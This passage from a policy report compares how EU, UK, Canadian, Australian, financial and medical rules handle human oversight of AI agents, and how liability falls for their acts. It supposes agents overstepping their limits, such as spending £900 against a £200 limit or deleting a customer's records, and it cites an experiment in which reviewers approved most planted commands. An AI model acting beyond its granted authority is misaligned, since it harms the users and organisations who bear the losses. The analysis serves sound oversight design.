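- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds them into the system or tells the deployer which ones to implement. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

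Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A trained employee who watches a dashboard and can stop the agent might be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act usually requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14's wording suits systems that give recommendations better than it suits agents. A recruiter can disregard a low score before rejecting anyone, but an agent's "output" may be a rejection email that the applicant has already read, so the power to override or reverse it does little. To make oversight of irreversible actions effective, a provider would probably need a checkpoint before them, though Article 14 doesn't mention checkpoints.

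### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

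Adding a person to the process can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if that person has real influence. According to Sourcepoint, a company that sells privacy software, the EU's data-protection authorities require the reviewer to consider other factors as well as the system's recommendation. The Dutch authority published guidance on this in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

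The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it.

The same reasoning matters for agents, which make many choices before a person sees the result. Suppose an agent reduces 200 job applicants to a shortlist of ten, and a manager carefully interviews all ten. The manager has real influence over who gets the job, but the agent alone rejected the other 190, so the interviews don't provide human oversight of most of the decisions.

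Britain relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, if it informs those people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

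UK law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, published draft guidance in March 2026 with its first detailed interpretation of the new rules, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Burges Salmon expects agents to make meaningful human involvement harder to achieve, because a reviewer may be unable to oversee the whole process independently or prove that the intervention was meaningful.

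The ICO also says an organisation can't blame its agent for poor compliance. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", an ICO official said in October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

### Public agencies in Canada and Australia

Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, regardless of the technology a department uses. Australia's criteria apply to a type of technology, so they cover agents whatever their job. An agent that only maintains a department's servers would come under Australia's criteria but not Canada's directive.

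The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to partial as well as full automation, so it covers an agent that summarises a client's file even if an officer makes the decision. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, but not laboratory tests or clerical tasks such as checking that a form has no empty boxes. Some institutions are exempt, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

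Before a system goes live, the department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage score determines the impact level:

| Level | Score | Impact | Human role in the directive's 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
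| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |

In the 2023 text, a Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* reports that the changes strengthened transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The assessment tool, updated in May 2026, still links the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

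A high mitigation score can remove the requirement for a person to make the decision. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. Suppose an agent that assesses benefit claims scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department scores at least 62 points for mitigation, the risk score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and the agent moves to Level II. Under the 2023 text, it could then decide claims alone. The measures that earn those points, such as audit trails and an appeals process, are valuable, but none guarantees that a person examines a claim before the agent refuses it.

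The tool's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer, so on questions about risk, ignorance lowers the score. A department that buys an agent from a secretive vendor could get a lower impact level than one that knows its agent's weaknesses.

Australia's criteria, which have no impact levels, require agencies to make a person accountable for the decisions that result from an agent, maintain supervision in or on the loop, and explain how the system reaches decisions. Accountability must cover agents that work together as well as alone. The Australian Government also wants agencies to monitor the whole system, including outside agents and tools. It lists human review at key stages and intervention before irreversible or high-risk actions as possible measures.

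The criteria suggest explaining decisions by recording the model's written reasoning, for example by prompting it to "think step-by-step". This reasoning is useful evidence, but it can omit what influenced the model's choice. An agency should also keep the files the agent opened and a record of the actions it took. Other criteria are recommendations, such as protecting an agent's memory from leaks and tampering, limiting how long it keeps information, and deciding which entry prevails when two conflict.

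The two approaches would treat the same benefits agent differently. In Canada, the department would have to publish its assessment, tell clients about recourse and, if the impact were high enough, have an officer make the final decision. In Australia, an official would have to be accountable for the agent, but the criteria would let it decide claims while someone monitored it. Other Australian law might still forbid the agent from deciding claims.

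Canada's separate guide comes closer to a rule about agents' actions. It advises government employees to include human confirmation whenever an agent sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates records, unless the action has demonstrably low impact and is trivial to reverse. It also recommends planning how much oversight the agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

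### Agents that move money

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. It sets out the FCA's expectations for agents and addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It explains how existing rules apply and creates no special licence for agents. The FCA's general page about AI says, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI."

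Whether a provider needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. It may not need authorisation for an agent that only displays a customer's balance, but it may for one that starts payments, arranges a loan or makes investment decisions. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that financial promotions and some information services may need authorisation too. A company can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, and it must reassess whether it needs authorisation whenever it adds functions. Stan (2026) notes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that the FCA can intervene against unauthorised services and has warned that it will do so if necessary.

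Authorised firms remain responsible for their agents, even if another company supplies the model, and senior managers answer for the systems in their area. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. The existing Consumer Duty, which governs how firms treat customers, also requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm.

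A bank must prepare for customers' agents as well as its own. It has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liability they would take on.

Liability for an agent's payments is uncertain because UK payment law depends on consent. A bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If a customer lets an agent spend up to £200 on a train ticket and it spends £900, the customer could argue that the payment was unauthorised. The bank could reply that the customer gave the agent the means to pay. The answer may depend on what the customer agreed to and whether the bank could see the £200 limit. A delegation record that the bank can check would therefore help to prevent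 and settle disputes.

In separate advice to consumers, the FCA describes several ways to authorise an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA has since outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

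These expectations affect the accounts office mostly through its suppliers. Paying its own invoices doesn't normally make the office a financial firm, but its bank is one and may refuse payments from an agent or set conditions on them. If the office offered its agent to other businesses as a payment service, it might need authorisation itself.

One agent can also come under several regulators. A personal agent that reads someone's messages, compares phone contracts and pays for one raises questions of privacy, competition, consumer protection and payments. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a March 2026 paper by four British regulators and reports that such overlaps expose gaps in rules written for separate sectors. The same regulators explain how existing law applies to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from their cooperation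 forum, the DRCF. In November, a joint letter from the DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that sell these agents.

### Agents in health care

Medical regulators mostly classify software by its medical purpose, so calling a product an agent or an assistant doesn't exempt it from the rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software.

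The law would treat each task of the hospital discharge agents described earlier separately. Booking an appointment is administrative and falls outside the device rules. Recommending a change in medication might qualify for the exemption if the clinician can see and assess the reasons for it. An agent that changed the order itself could not rely on the exemption, because no clinician would review a recommendation. The hospital's ban on such changes therefore has legal as well as medical benefits.

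The exemption also depends on how people use the software. If a clinician has 30 seconds to approve each of 60 drafts, an agent described as advisory may in practice be making the decisions.

Separate laws determine who may practise medicine. American states generally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, so software that renews prescriptions needs special permission even if it is accurate. Utah allowed Doctronic's pilot under a state programme that can temporarily relax rules for AI companies. A hospital in another state can't simply copy the pilot, and FDA approval would not by itself authorise the software to prescribe.

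### Who answers for an unauthorised act

An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it pay. Responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed it, the company that developed it or the person who used it, and sometimes on more than one.

A person harmed by an agent usually turns first to the organisation that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

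The decision is a limited precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and because the chatbot only gave wrong information. But a company that can't disown its chatbot's statements will probably find it even harder to disown a purchase by an agent it gave a payment card to.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that contracts made by automated trading programs were valid, even though a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led the programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, had reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its agreement with the trader, B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what its programmer knew when he wrote the program.

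That approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. The developer of a language-model agent may not know what contracts it will make, and the user may have given it only a general instruction. Courts will need another way to decide what the agent's side knew, such as asking what its owner learned from alerts and when. The case also matters for recovery plans, because an organisation may be able to undo a transaction in its software but have no legal right to do so.

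California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault.

The last of these arguments will matter most between businesses. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records after its vendor changes the model without notice. The company that deployed the agent can't blame it, but can try to show that the vendor's change caused the deletion. The vendor can reply that the company gave the agent permission to delete records and kept no backup. Logs and records of who approved each permission then become evidence about how to divide the loss.

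European developers will face stricter liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury and damage to personal property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by companies, so a business whose agent paid a fraudster couldn't claim under it.

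In the Harris Joinery case, the office would normally still owe £3,200, because paying an impostor doesn't usually discharge a debt. The office's claim against the agent's vendor would depend largely on their contract, and software contracts often limit the vendor's liability. If a clerk had used the agent to make an unauthorized payment, the office might discipline the clerk, but it could still be bound by a contract with a supplier who reasonably believed the payment or order was genuine.

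Agents can bind the consumers who use them, too. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight may therefore owe the airline for it, unless another law or the airline's terms allow cancellation.

### Whether anyone can verify "human oversight"

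A requirement is verifiable if two independent auditors with the same records would usually agree on whether an organisation has met it. Most rules on human oversight are only partly verifiable.

| Requirement | What an auditor can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| EU: people can override and stop the system | Whether the stop mechanism works, and how quickly | Whether oversight is "effective" and reviewers are aware of automation bias |
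| UK: "meaningful human involvement" | Whether the reviewer had the evidence and the authority to disagree | How much influence is enough |
| Canada: a person makes the final decision | Whether every high-impact decision has a named decision-maker | Whether that person examined the case |
| Australia: supervision in or on the loop | Whether a person approves or monitors the agent's work | Which actions must wait, and how fast someone must respond |
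| FCA: controls that suit the system's autonomy | Whether the firm has documented its risks and controls | Whether the controls are strong enough |

It is easiest to verify that a person was present and that a control existed, but neither shows whether the person would have noticed a bad decision. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved more than 86% of them, and each approval would have produced a record naming a human decision-maker.

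Australia's requirement is the least demanding of the five because it allows either form of supervision and doesn't specify which actions need which. An agency could comply by asking an official to watch a dashboard for 20 agents, although the official would probably miss most errors. Canada's directive is clearer about who decides, but an officer who accepts every recommendation would still formally satisfy it. Under the British test, the quality of human involvement matters, but auditors could easily disagree about how to judge it.

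Regulators have reasons to avoid precise rules. A rule that a person must approve every payment would be easy to verify but would produce thousands of careless approvals. A limit that suits a bank might make no sense in a hospital, and a detailed rule can become outdated within a year. The FCA says it relies on principles and outcomes so that firms can adapt to new technology.

Technical standards can provide some of the missing detail without changing the law. European standards bodies are writing them for high-risk systems, and their slow progress was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its rules for those systems. To make oversight verifiable, a standard could require each organisation to list the actions that need approval and the evidence reviewers see. It could also require the organisation to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch and how long it takes to stop the agent.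 The thresholds for these measurements could vary with the possible harm.

Organisations can collect this evidence before the standards are ready. An employer asked to prove that its oversight of a recruitment agent is meaningful could show that its reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors. That would be stronger evidence than the share of the agent's proposed rejections that reviewers changed.
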